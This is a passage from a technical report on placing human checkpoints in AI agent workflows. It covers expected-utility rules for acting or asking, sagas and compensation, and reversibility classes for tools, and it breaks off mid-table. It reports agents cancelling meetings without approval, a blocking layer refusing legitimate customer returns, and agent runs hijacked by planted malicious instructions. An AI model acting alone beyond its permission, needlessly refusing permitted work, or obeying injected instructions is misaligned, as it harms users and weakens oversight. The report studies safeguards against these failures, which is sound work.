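The firm could also postpone the deletion. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, at first for the development of wild land. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry separately studied irreversible decisions with uncertain benefits. They showed that if the decision-maker will learn more later, it can be best to wait even when waiting has drawbacks. Someone who ignores this future learning will commit too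 readily. The value of keeping the choice open became known as quasi-option value, and Henry called the resulting caution the irreversibility effect.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares this idea with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's later theory of business investment, in which a firm can also gain by waiting to learn more. According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

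Suppose the billing firm keeps the old database for 30 days after the emails go out, and customers' complaints reveal nine in ten errors in that time. The expected saving is 0.096 × 0.9 × 3,000, or about 258 minutes, minus the cost of keeping the database. This is more than the 143 minutes from the owner's check, because a customer who has paid twice is more likely to notice the error than an owner looking at ordinary invoices. The calculation is the same as for a check, except that the share of errors found during the wait replaces the reviewer's detection rate.

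The OECD's chapter *Quasi-option value* notes that delay has no benefit when it cannot resolve the uncertainty. If the billing agent pauses for a week between steps 7 and 8 and nobody looks at its work, the firm learns almost nothing, because no customer has yet seen an invoice. A human check is therefore more useful than a delay before step 8, while before step 11 a delay may provide most of the information the firm needs.

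An agent can sometimes commit in small amounts, for example by sending 20 invoices and waiting for replies before sending the rest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that when people can choose how much to commit, the irreversibility effect fails under some assumptions about how they trade benefits now against benefits later, but holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. The deletion meets that condition because the firm can do much more about a mapping error if it still has the old database.

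### Acting, asking or doing nothing

When a user's goal is uncertain, a program can act, ask the user or do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) explains how to choose among these, with LookOut as its example. LookOut was a Microsoft research program that helped people make appointments from their email. Whenever a user opened a message, it estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

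Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected utility of acting is

*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

where *u* is the value of each outcome to the user. Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form, and the program chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Each formula is a straight line when plotted against *p*. Acting is usually best if the user wants the action and worst if not, with asking in between, so the lines cross at two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two and acts above the upper one.

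Let *p* be the probability that the billing agent's work so far is right. Suppose asking takes ten minutes, the owner always answers correctly, a wrong deletion loses 3,000 minutes, and needlessly keeping the old database loses 60. The expected loss in minutes is then 60*p* for doing nothing, 10 for asking and 3,000(1 − *p*) for deleting. The agent should leave the database alone if *p* is below 0.17, delete it without asking if *p* is above 0.997, and ask otherwise. After ten steps *p* is about 0.90, so it should ask.

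The thresholds are very different at step 7. If switching back takes 20 minutes, going ahead loses an expected 20(1 − *p*) minutes, which is less than the time lost by asking whenever *p* is above one half. By then, the agent's work has about a 0.94 probability of being right, so it should switch billing over without asking. Under a fixed rule such as "ask when less than 95% sure", the agent would interrupt the owner here, but it would delete the database without asking if it were 96% sure.

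Horvitz also made the utilities depend on circumstances. For example, an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting is higher. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. An agent's owner could do the same for each tool instead of estimating every loss in minutes.

LookOut's mistakes were easy to correct because it showed the user a draft appointment to edit or discard. Mistakes in a long plan are harder to correct. At step 7, the rule counts only the 20 minutes needed to switch back, although an error missed there may reach customers one step later. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that this is why rules for declining a single prediction don't carry over directly to agents. An agent has to account for uncertainty built up over earlier steps, actions it can no longer reverse and the later effects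 of a mistake.

### Planning beyond a single question

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, an office system that gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software agent. The agent could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. At first, the agents learned from examples when to act and when to ask. In use, an agent that had asked would wait indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers then added a five-minute limit, after which the agent acted on its own.

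The agents then made four mistakes. One cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when it got no answer within the time limit. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. Scerri and colleagues concluded that the agents had to consider how much harm a wrong decision could do and plan several moves ahead, instead of choosing once between asking and acting.

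Their new version could combine questions, waiting and postponements into a sequence. If a person answers at time *t* with probability density *P*(*t*), the decision has quality *Q*(*t*), and waiting until then costs *W*(*t*), asking and waiting has the expected utility

∫ *P*(*t*) × (*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)) d*t*

Similar terms cover what the agent does if the user doesn't answer. Postponing a meeting has drawbacks but gives the user more time to reply, which preserves option value. The agents chose among these sequences with a Markov decision process, a model that lists possible situations, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what follows. Software then works backwards to find the best action in every situation, much as Zhou and colleagues' calculation does for checks.

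The best sequence depended on where the user was. People at their desks replied in five minutes on average, but those carrying a handheld computer took an hour. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model's score for acting alone was 14.8, compared with 41.9 for asking and then acting if no answer came, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. The last score fell to about −60 million when the user was away from the department, because the modeled harm from keeping colleagues waiting grew exponentially.

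The agents ran for seven months in 2000, with up to ten users, and monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays without asking. None of the four failures happened again. An agent now asked before cancelling a meeting because the model assigned a large penalty to a wrong cancellation, and it chose one long postponement over many short ones. Most of the remaining mistakes were questions the agents asked a few minutes too early.

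This is a before-and-after comparison in one research group whose members included the designers, so it can't show how much the planning model contributed. The model's values were also partly set by hand. In simulations, Scerri and colleagues found that small changes to their chosen values made little difference, but other settings could change the agent's behaviour abruptly. Agents asked most often when the penalty for rescheduling was moderate, because they could safely reschedule on their own when it was low and could be confident that they shouldn't when it was very high.

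Users who didn't want to rely on the calculation could forbid an action in certain situations or require the agent to ask first, and the software planned around these constraints. If the constraints ruled out every action in some situation, the agent also avoided earlier actions that might lead there. A billing agent that may not delete the database without approval could plan in the same way, for instance by asking for approval while the owner is still at work.

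Acting without an answer after a time limit can make sense for a meeting, since everyone else loses time while the agent waits. The billing agent should stay stopped if the owner doesn't answer, because losing an old database would be much worse than keeping it.

### What asking for help can guarantee

These calculations need estimates of probabilities and losses beforehand. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may have no estimates, and it can't learn by trial and error if a single error is irreparable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether such an agent can stay safe by asking a person (a "mentor") for help, without asking at almost every step.

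In their model, the agent faces *T* situations in a row and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all *T* situations. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

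Their first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as the job gets longer. This means there are cases in which the mentor would certainly be safe but the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and makes the safe action in each one independent of the others, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and an agent asks 1,000 questions, each in a different section, over a million steps. It has to guess in the other 9,000 sections and guesses wrong about 450,000 times. With the payoffs used in the proof, each wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and about a 1 in 40,000 chance on average, but the agent's chance of finishing the job without a catastrophe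 is only about 1 in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues then prove that the agent can do much better under two conditions. The first, local generalisation, requires that the mentor's action in one situation be almost as safe in a similar one, with any extra risk limited by how different the two situations are. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if catastrophes were impossible. Their algorithm mostly follows its best current guess about the mentor's policy, but asks for help if the mentor has never advised the action it is about to take in a sufficiently similar situation. Both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help then approach zero as the job gets longer.

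The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be just as careless. Plaut and colleagues therefore argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid applications that have no such mentor.

This first model measures the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't account for an important feature of long plans, which is that a bad early step can put the agent in a worse position later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where actions change what comes next and nobody can reset the agent. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point and follows a separate path. Under similar conditions, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's,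 and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero, as in the first model.

That share can fall very slowly. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to

*T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, a million steps would require about 100,000 questions with two dimensions and more than 500,000 with ten. The agent starts with no knowledge in this model, and the researchers expect that earlier data would reduce the number considerably.

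They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because it takes a lot of computation and needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Similarity is hard to measure in the billing example, where the price field probably looks like price fields the agent has mapped before, so the agent would have no reason to ask about the missing period. The theorems give a good reason to stop in unfamiliar situations, but an agent can also make an irreversible mistake in one that looks familiar.

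### Matching the check to the action

A recent system applies the value-of-a-check formula to each tool call. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, published in October, describe a layer of software between an agent and its tools that chooses how closely to check each action before it runs. The main options are to run the action directly, verify it automatically, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm) or send it to a person for approval. For each permitted option *m*, the software calculates

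*J*(*m*) = *γ*(*m*) × *p* × *c* + *λk*(*m*) + *μh*(*m*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the action is wrong, *c* is the estimated harm if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *γ*(*m*) is the share of errors that get past the check. The last two terms are weighted penalties for computing and for interrupting people. CASEL chooses the option with the lowest total. A check catches a share 1 − *γ*(*m*) of errors, so it lowers the total whenever the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the penalties it adds.

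The table below applies the rule to three actions, each 20% likely to be wrong, using the paper's nominal weights. A dash marks an option that CASEL doesn't allow for that type of action in the simulation.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only search | 0.05 | **0.01** | 0.02 | – | – |
| Reversible edit | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.04** | – |
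| Irreversible transfer | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | **0.06** |

CASEL runs the search, tries the edit in a sandbox and asks a person about the transfer. A rule based only on uncertainty would treat all three actions alike.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with no real agents or reviewers. They used 20 random seeds, each producing 6,000 runs of 20 actions. Of these actions, 58% only read information, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. A run counted as harmful if at least one action with a harm of 0.45 or more went wrong. Every method in the table below used the same amount of computing, except the one without checks.

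| How the checks were allocated | Harmful runs | Runs with no failed action | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 29.48% | 0% |
| By uncertainty (*p*) | 14.75% | 48.79% | 6.9% |
| By possible harm (*c*) | 4.38% | 43.54% | 13.8% |
| By the product *p* × *c* | 5.82% | 46.26% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 47.01% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with automatic verification only | 15.53% | 46.56% | 0% |
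| CASEL with a risk budget | 11.82% | 45.82% | 4.3% |

CASEL had less than half as many harmful runs as the method that ranked actions by uncertainty. Slightly more of CASEL's runs included a failed action, because checking by uncertainty also catches many harmless mistakes. Ranking actions by the product of probability and harm prevented slightly more harmful runs than CASEL, but it sent 45% more actions to a person, about 2.5 per run instead of 1.7. The choice between these two methods depends on how reviewers respond to extra requests, and the simulation did not include reviewer fatigue.

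Ranking by possible harm alone produced the fewest harmful runs, although its average harm per run was higher than CASEL's. An owner could approximate this ranking with a list of dangerous tools, without estimating how likely the agent is to be wrong. Because that probability is hard to obtain, this may be the most practical result in the paper.

When the researchers removed the part of CASEL that considers reversibility, harmful runs rose to 15.53%. They conclude that matching the check to the type of action provides most of the benefit. But this version could only use automatic verification, so it lost both the sandbox and human approval. The result shows that these stronger checks matter in the simulation, but it doesn't isolate the value of knowing which actions are reversible.

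The risk budget was meant to limit the harm that builds up over a run. The software added up *p* × *c* for every action it ran directly and required a check before any action that would push the total past a limit. With the budget, the share of harmful runs rose from 7.02% to 11.82% for the same amount of computation. Once the budget was used up, the software used its checks on low-risk actions late in the run, leaving fewer for dangerous ones. The risk estimates were also too low to support a guarantee, because the true risk exceeded the estimate on 54% of the steps the software ran directly.

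Accumulated risk can still matter. In the simulation, some runs are harder than others, but one failed action never makes a later action wrong, so there are no latent errors for a late check to find. Including such errors changes the result for the billing agent's deletion, which has a harm of 1. If *p* is only the 1% chance of a mistake at that step, CASEL's formula favours deleting the database directly, at 0.01 compared with 0.05 for human approval. If *p* is instead the 9.6% chance of an error anywhere in the first ten steps, human approval narrowly becomes the best option. A rule of this kind works for dependent steps only if its probability of error includes errors carried over from earlier steps.

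Zhang and colleagues also assume the effect of each check. They set the detection rate at 58% for automatic verification, 85% for the sandbox and 96% for human approval, and state that they did not measure these rates. If a person caught only half of the errors, human approval of the irreversible transfer in the example would score 0.14, worse than automatic verification at 0.10. The formula would then no longer assign human approval to the most dangerous actions.

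A further test halved the effectiveness of every check without giving CASEL this information. Harmful runs rose to 21.0%, compared with 24.3% when checks were allocated by uncertainty. Halving the probability estimates gave 16.6%, and halving the harm estimates gave 18.8%. Both results were again better than allocation by uncertainty and within 0.6 percentage points of the product rule. Considering harm therefore still helped despite some large errors in the inputs, but the amount of harm changed by a factor of two or three.

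Neither verification nor a sandbox can fix mistakes that come from unclear instructions. When the researchers left out part of the user's intention in 10% of actions, 19.1% of CASEL's runs were harmful. Letting it ask a clarifying question whenever an instruction seemed ambiguous reduced this to 8.4%. The billing agent might have avoided its mistake by asking the owner at step 2 whether any customers pay yearly. Answering that question takes the owner less time than reviewing the finished mapping.

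## What rollback and sagas show about undoing agent actions

In the models so far, the set of steps an agent can undo is fixed. Since the 1970s, database engineers have worked on ways to make more steps undoable and to order the rest safely. Both methods change where a human checkpoint belongs.

### Rollback and its limits

A transaction is a group of database operations that either all take effect or all have no effect. While one is running, the database keeps the old value of everything it changes and hides the new values from other users. If an operation fails, the database restores the old values, which is called rollback. If they all succeed, the transaction commits, and its changes become permanent and visible. Suppose the billing agent loads all the customer records at step 5 in one transaction. If the connection drops halfway, rollback leaves the new system empty instead of partly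 loaded, and other users never see the unfinished version.

Rollback stops working once a transaction is committed. Waghmare and Sufi tested rollback with a tool that lets agents update a SQLite database. The tool commits every update before it reports back to the agent, so there was no open transaction for a later rollback command to cancel.

An agent could in principle keep one transaction open for the whole job and commit only when the owner approves. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) explains that this works badly because a long transaction holds on to database resources and delays the shorter, more common ones. In the billing firm, staff might be unable to enter orders while the owner was at lunch. Outside systems are a harder problem because no database can recall an email or reverse a charge that a payment company has processed.

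### How a saga works

Garcia-Molina and Salem's alternative, the saga, splits a long job into a sequence of short transactions. Each one commits on its own, and other people's work can run in between. For every transaction *T*<sub>*i*</sub>, the designer also provides a compensating transaction *C*<sub>*i*</sub> that offsets it. If *T*<sub>*j*</sub> fails, the system runs

*C*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, *C*<sub>*j*−2</sub>, …, *C*<sub>1</sub>

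Say the firm has 200 customers, and the payment company blocks its account after the agent has charged 120 of them. The saga then runs backwards:

1. Refund the 120 charges.
2. Issue credit notes for the invoices.
3. Switch live billing back to the old system.
4. Empty the new system.

For this to work, each charge has to be its own transaction. Otherwise the failure would leave "charge the cards" half done, and the saga has no compensation for a partly completed step.

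This guarantee is weaker than rollback. The software architecture reference site arc42 notes that audit records remain after compensation, as does anything others have already observed. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a current guide for cloud developers, lists problems that can arise when unfinished work isn't hidden. Another program may read a change that the saga later withdraws, or two sagas may overwrite each other's updates. In the firm, a salesperson might see a new invoice and phone the customer about it an hour before the credit note goes out.

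Compensation can also fail, so Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* recommends recording the system's progress and making every undo step idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. For example, "refund charge 4711" can be idempotent, unlike "send this customer 600 euros".

In an example from the same guide, a traveller has booked three flights, but the chosen hotel turns out to be full. Undoing everything would cancel the flights, although another hotel would probably do. Microsoft advises leaving this decision to the customer and, more generally, pausing for human review when a failure is ambiguous or has a large impact. The position of this checkpoint can't be planned in advance, because it depends on where the failure happens.

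Sagas start compensating only when something fails visibly. In this report's running example, the billing agent's mapping mistake causes no visible failure, so every transaction in the saga commits, and compensation can't start until a customer calls. Compensation is still useful then, because the saga's log lists every charge to refund.

### Pivot steps and where to ask

Some steps have no compensation, so the designer needs another way to make sure that the job doesn't end half done. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, presented a model in which the parts of a job are either compensable or retriable. Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001), in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems*, credit them with allowing one further part, the pivot, and define the three types as follows:

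- A step is retriable if it is certain to succeed after a finite number of attempts. Paying money into a bank account is retriable because accounts usually have no upper limit. Withdrawing money isn't, because the balance may be too low.
- A step is compensable if a further transaction can offset it after it has committed.
- A pivot is neither. Their example is buying a non-refundable plane ticket: the buyer can't return it, and no number of attempts will produce a ticket for a full flight.

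A job may contain only one pivot. If it had two, the first could succeed and the second fail, and the system could then neither undo the job nor finish it. For the same reason, all compensable steps must come before the pivot and all retriable steps after it. This order ensures that the system can always undo the job before the pivot and finish it afterward.

An action's type depends on what other people may do before anyone tries to undo it. Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava describe a $100 transfer between accounts at two banks. The withdrawal is compensable because the bank can put the money back, but the deposit isn't, because the recipient may have spent the money and taking it back would overdraw the account. Recovering a mistaken payment from a customer can fail for the same reason.

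An alternative can replace a retry. In the travel example, the plan after buying the non-refundable ticket is to rent a car, or to book a seat in a limousine if no car is available. This satisfies the rule as long as the last alternative is sure to work.

Microsoft uses "pivot" more loosely to mean the point of no return, which may be an irreversible step, the last step the system can undo, or the first step it can only retry. The billing plan needs this looser meaning because sending the emails at step 10 crosses the point of no return, even though the step is retriable (the agent can resend an email until it arrives).

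The ordering rule also implies that an agent should first do everything that can be undone, ask the human just before the pivot, and leave only retriable steps for afterwards. This placement agrees with the previous section's formula, under which a check is worth most just before a commitment boundary. Microsoft's guide has a similar rule for software, under which irreversible steps occur only after all critical validations have succeeded.

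A "retriable" step will finish, but its result may still be wrong. An agent that writes its emails after the owner's approval can make new mistakes in them, so the text and recipient list should be final before the owner reviews them. The database rule also ignores the cost of compensation. It puts invoices and charges before the pivot, so a single check just before step 10 would come too late to prevent wrong charges. That is why the calculation in the previous section put another check before step 8.

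### A better order for the billing plan

The original plan already follows the rule in part. It charges the cards before sending the emails, which is right because a card can be declined. If one card in fifty is declined, the chance that all 200 charges go through is less than 2%, so thanking everyone for their payment before charging the cards would almost certainly be wrong for somebody.

The report to the owner should come before the first invoice, when it could serve as the basis for a checkpoint. At step 12, it describes things that nobody can change. Deleting the old database should come last, since the firm needs it to repair everything else.

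Retrying is risky if the agent doesn't know whether its last attempt worked. If the connection drops after it sends a charge but before it gets a response, trying again may make the customer pay twice. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a layer of software between agents and their tools that records the intended action, carries it out and then records the outcome. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, the software does not treat the action as failed or send it again. It can request a receipt from the outside service, if the service supports this, or otherwise mark the job as needing attention. Zhang does not claim that the system can roll back irreversible effects. The billing agent should also stop when it can't tell whether a charge went through, so even the steps after the pivot may need an unplanned human checkpoint.

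### Moving the boundary instead of the checkpoint

Engineers can also change the plan so that fewer steps have effects before somebody has looked.

The simplest method is a dry run, in which a tool shows what it would change without changing it. Waghmare and Sufi tested the preview mode of a file-editing tool twice, and it didn't change a single byte of the files. But a preview can go out of date. If a customer cancels between the preview and the real run, the approved invoice is wrong. Microsoft's saga guide recommends rereading the values just before an update and, if they have changed, stopping the step and restarting the saga as needed. An agent could do this after each approval, so that it makes only the changes the owner saw.

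Staging goes further by having the agent prepare the invoices, charges and emails as drafts and release them together after one approval. Microsoft similarly recommends putting updates in a saga's retriable steps, after the pivot, so that programs don't read changes the saga may undo.

Two-phase commit extends the idea to several databases. A coordinator first asks each database to prepare, and a database that agrees guarantees that it will be able to commit. If all of them agree, the coordinator tells them to commit; otherwise they all roll back. A human checkpoint between the two phases would be ideal in one respect, because every database would be ready to commit but none would have done so yet. But Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava point out that some independent systems have no such prepared state, and that waiting in it can block the others and cause long delays. A person might take an hour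 to answer, which is much longer than databases normally wait.

Holds avoid some of this waiting by expiring. Microsoft suggests locking every resource a job needs for a short, limited time, then finishing the work before the locks expire. A hold on a payment card works similarly. The seller reserves an amount and either collects it later or lets the reservation lapse. The agent learns whether a card will be declined before anything else depends on it. But the customer can see the hold and can't spend the money, so a wrong hold of 600 euros already does some harm.

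Delayed deletion gives the firm waiting time, the value of which is calculated in the previous section. The system hides the old database at once but erases it only after, say, 30 days. This helps only if the agent lacks permission to shorten the delay.

With these methods, the billing plan could look like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | If the owner finds a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Read, map, copy, convert, load and compare; draft the invoices, charges and emails | Discard the drafts and correct the work |
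| **Human checkpoint** | Report to the owner and wait | |
| Release | Switch billing over, send the invoices, charge the cards, send the emails | Credit notes, refunds and apologies |
| Wait | Hide the old database for 30 days | Restore it |
| Erase | Delete the old database | Nothing |

With the previous section's invented numbers, there is an 8.6% chance of an error by the end of these nine preparation steps, and catching it here averts all 3,600 minutes of loss. A single check that catches half of such errors therefore saves about 156 minutes on average. The best single check in the original order saved 143 and came after the wrong charges had been made. Keeping the old database for 30 days would save about 140 minutes more if customers reveal nine in ten of the remaining errors. That would bring the new order's total to about 296 minutes with one check, compared with 216 for the old order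 with two.

Staging the invoices as drafts means a reviewer can still prevent the loss, but it doesn't make the reviewer more likely to notice the mapping mistake, because an invoice for 600 euros looks just as ordinary in draft.

### Agents that compensate for failures

Several research systems have adapted sagas to agents. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), for example, gives each agent operation a compensating operation and records which operations depend on which. If a flight falls through, it follows these dependencies to the hotel and train bookings that no longer make sense and cancels them. It also logs the reasons for each decision, which ordinary workflow software doesn't do, and uses separate agents to check the work at critical points.

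In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object that SagaLLM relies too heavily on a language model. The model writes the plan, turns it into code, finds the compensation for each operation and works out what information that compensation needs, and it can make mistakes at any step. An unexpected event during the job also sends SagaLLM back to planning, which may trigger more cancellations.

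RAC leaves planning to the agent and handles only recovery. It records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, fixed code takes over:

1. Try again, if the error looks temporary.
2. Look for another tool that does the same job.
3. If neither works, go through the log backwards and compensate for each completed call.
4. Tell the agent what happened, so that it can decide what to do next.

Developers can state in advance which tool reverses which, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If they don't, RAC asks a language model.

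Perera and colleagues first used a benchmark of simulated customer service. They counted a run as a success if the agent either completed the task or handed the case to a person without leaving anything half done. A plain agent succeeded on 82% of airline tasks and 45% of telecom tasks, compared with 97% and 100% for SagaLLM and 97% and 99% for RAC. SagaLLM completed only 2% of the telecom tasks itself, while RAC completed 99%.

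They then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. All systems used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three runs each.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines fail for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

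The last task is a pure saga, since the agent only has to cancel the first two bookings. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, none of the four systems succeeded at it in any run. The researchers suspect that the model made things up, but three runs are too few to tell. In a separate trial without limits on time or computing, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning on the task with permanent failures and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

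This comparison favours RAC for reasons that have little to do with its design. SagaLLM's published code did not run, and Chang and Geng did not reply to a request for help, so Perera and colleagues repaired the code themselves. In most tests, RAC also used a language model to find the compensations, a practice that Perera and colleagues criticise in SagaLLM. On one scheduling task, RAC's result with the same model is three out of three in one part of the paper and one out of three in another.

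If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which is more worrying for checkpoint placement. Perera and colleagues call this assumption a simplification that may need more work. In the billing plan, it would mean treating the emails and the deletion like reading a record. The agent should instead stop before calling a tool if no compensation is found for it.

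STRATUS, a system in which agents repair faults in cloud services, limits the damage by working in small batches. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it saves the state before each batch and keeps a stack of the actions it has carried out. It then measures the fault's severity and decides whether to keep the batch or have a separate agent undo it. This works when there is a numerical measure of whether things have got worse, but the billing firm has none for a wrong mapping.

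*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offer any form of rollback, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 cover restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished job and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues consider the last kind the most important and the rarest.

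### Blocking actions that have no inverse

POLAR, which Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for a way to undo an action before the action runs, whereas Perera and colleagues' system looks for one after something has failed. For every tool that changes something, a person writes down what would reverse the change and how much would be lost. Before each call to such a tool, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of inverse steps and scores it from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores 1, compensation scored 0.81 or 0.855 in the tests depending on what is lost, and an irreversible action scores 0. The weakest step determines the sequence's score. If the score is below 0.80, POLAR blocks the call, whereas CASEL would usually send such an action to a person.

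Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks from the same customer-service benchmark, attempting 150 runs for each combination. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, and the two stronger models lost 0.07 and 0.12. On retail tasks, five of the six models scored lower, one by 0.24.

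The reason may be that an irreversible action can still be exactly what the user wants. In the log of 1,745 blocked decisions, the retail tool that POLAR blocked most often was the one for returning delivered goods, which a customer may legitimately request.

Even the gains on airline tasks may have little to do with finding inverses. In another test, the researchers removed every entry except exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so POLAR then refused nearly every change. This version raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may do better on these tasks when something stops it from acting. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the results don't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

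When an action has no inverse, it therefore seems better to ask the user than to refuse. POLAR has a setting that asks the user to confirm, but Kang and colleagues withheld the scores for that setting because their records conflicted. Asking also gives a person more requests to answer, and Waghmare and Sufi provide the best figures on how many.

### Classifying 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes and suggest a policy for each. They applied the scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call tools.

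| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that nobody outside has seen changed | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
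| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Never act without authorisation | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are irreversible and only 18 are compensable. Sagas mainly help with compensable steps, so for most of these tools a saga would have no compensating action to run. These counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool, which may be why Anthropic's sample of real tool calls contained so few irreversible ones. The scheme classes any tool it doesn't recognise as R4 unless a trusted source describes it, which is the safe version of RAC's assumption.

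MCP tools can carry hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools with comparable hints. The results differed from the researchers' own labels for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints were stricter for 85 of these and more lenient for 33. An agent that relied on the hints would have acted without asking on 20 tools where the researchers' labels require approval, and would have asked for approval on 41 where they don't. The hints never matched the labels for compensable tools, because no hint indicates that a further action can offset the first.

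This isn't an error rate for the hints, because the researchers' own labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a stricter class and six to a more lenient one. The review was hardly independent either, since 139 of the new ratings were AI proposals that Sufi approved in batches. Some proposals were wrong. One rated a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool has an option that writes the results to a file. Much of the disagreement was about who can carry out the recovery and whether it matters that an outsider may have seen the result, and a single class label doesn't specify either.

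### Counting the requests

Waghmare and Sufi then took 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted the points where each policy would have stopped the agent to ask a human. They did not run any agents again. In 949 of the runs, the material the agent read contained planted malicious instructions. The other 1,209 were the harmless runs described in the first section.

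| When the policy asks | Requests in harmless runs | Requests per harmless run | Attack actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 0.90 | 9 of 29 |
| Before anything that writes | 1,895 | 1.57 | 18 of 29 |
| By reversibility class, allowing for what the agent has read | 1,904 | 1.57 | 29 of 29 |

The last column covers only successful attacks that the researchers could trace to one action. Once the agent has read something, the policy in the last row treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. It stopped 11 more attack actions, all because it counted fetching a web page as a way to leak data. When the researchers counted fetching a web page as ordinary reading, the result fell back to 18.

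The class of an action therefore depends on the steps before it as well as on the tool. If the billing agent looks up a help page before step 1, the request can reveal very little. After the agent has read the customer records, the same kind of request could send a customer's address to an outsider, and nobody could undo the disclosure.

Classifying actions by reversibility produced no fewer requests than asking before every write. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 (15%) would have gone through without a request. An owner who wants fewer interruptions has to do more than label actions correctly. Staging could combine several requests into one, and a budget for compensable actions could remove some altogether.

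### Restoring the old state can erase later work

Saving the earlier state can also reduce requests by making more actions restorable. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. They let an agent edit a file, sometimes had somebody else edit it afterwards, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. Every result in the table was the same for all four files.

| Later edit by somebody else | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
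|---|---|---|---|
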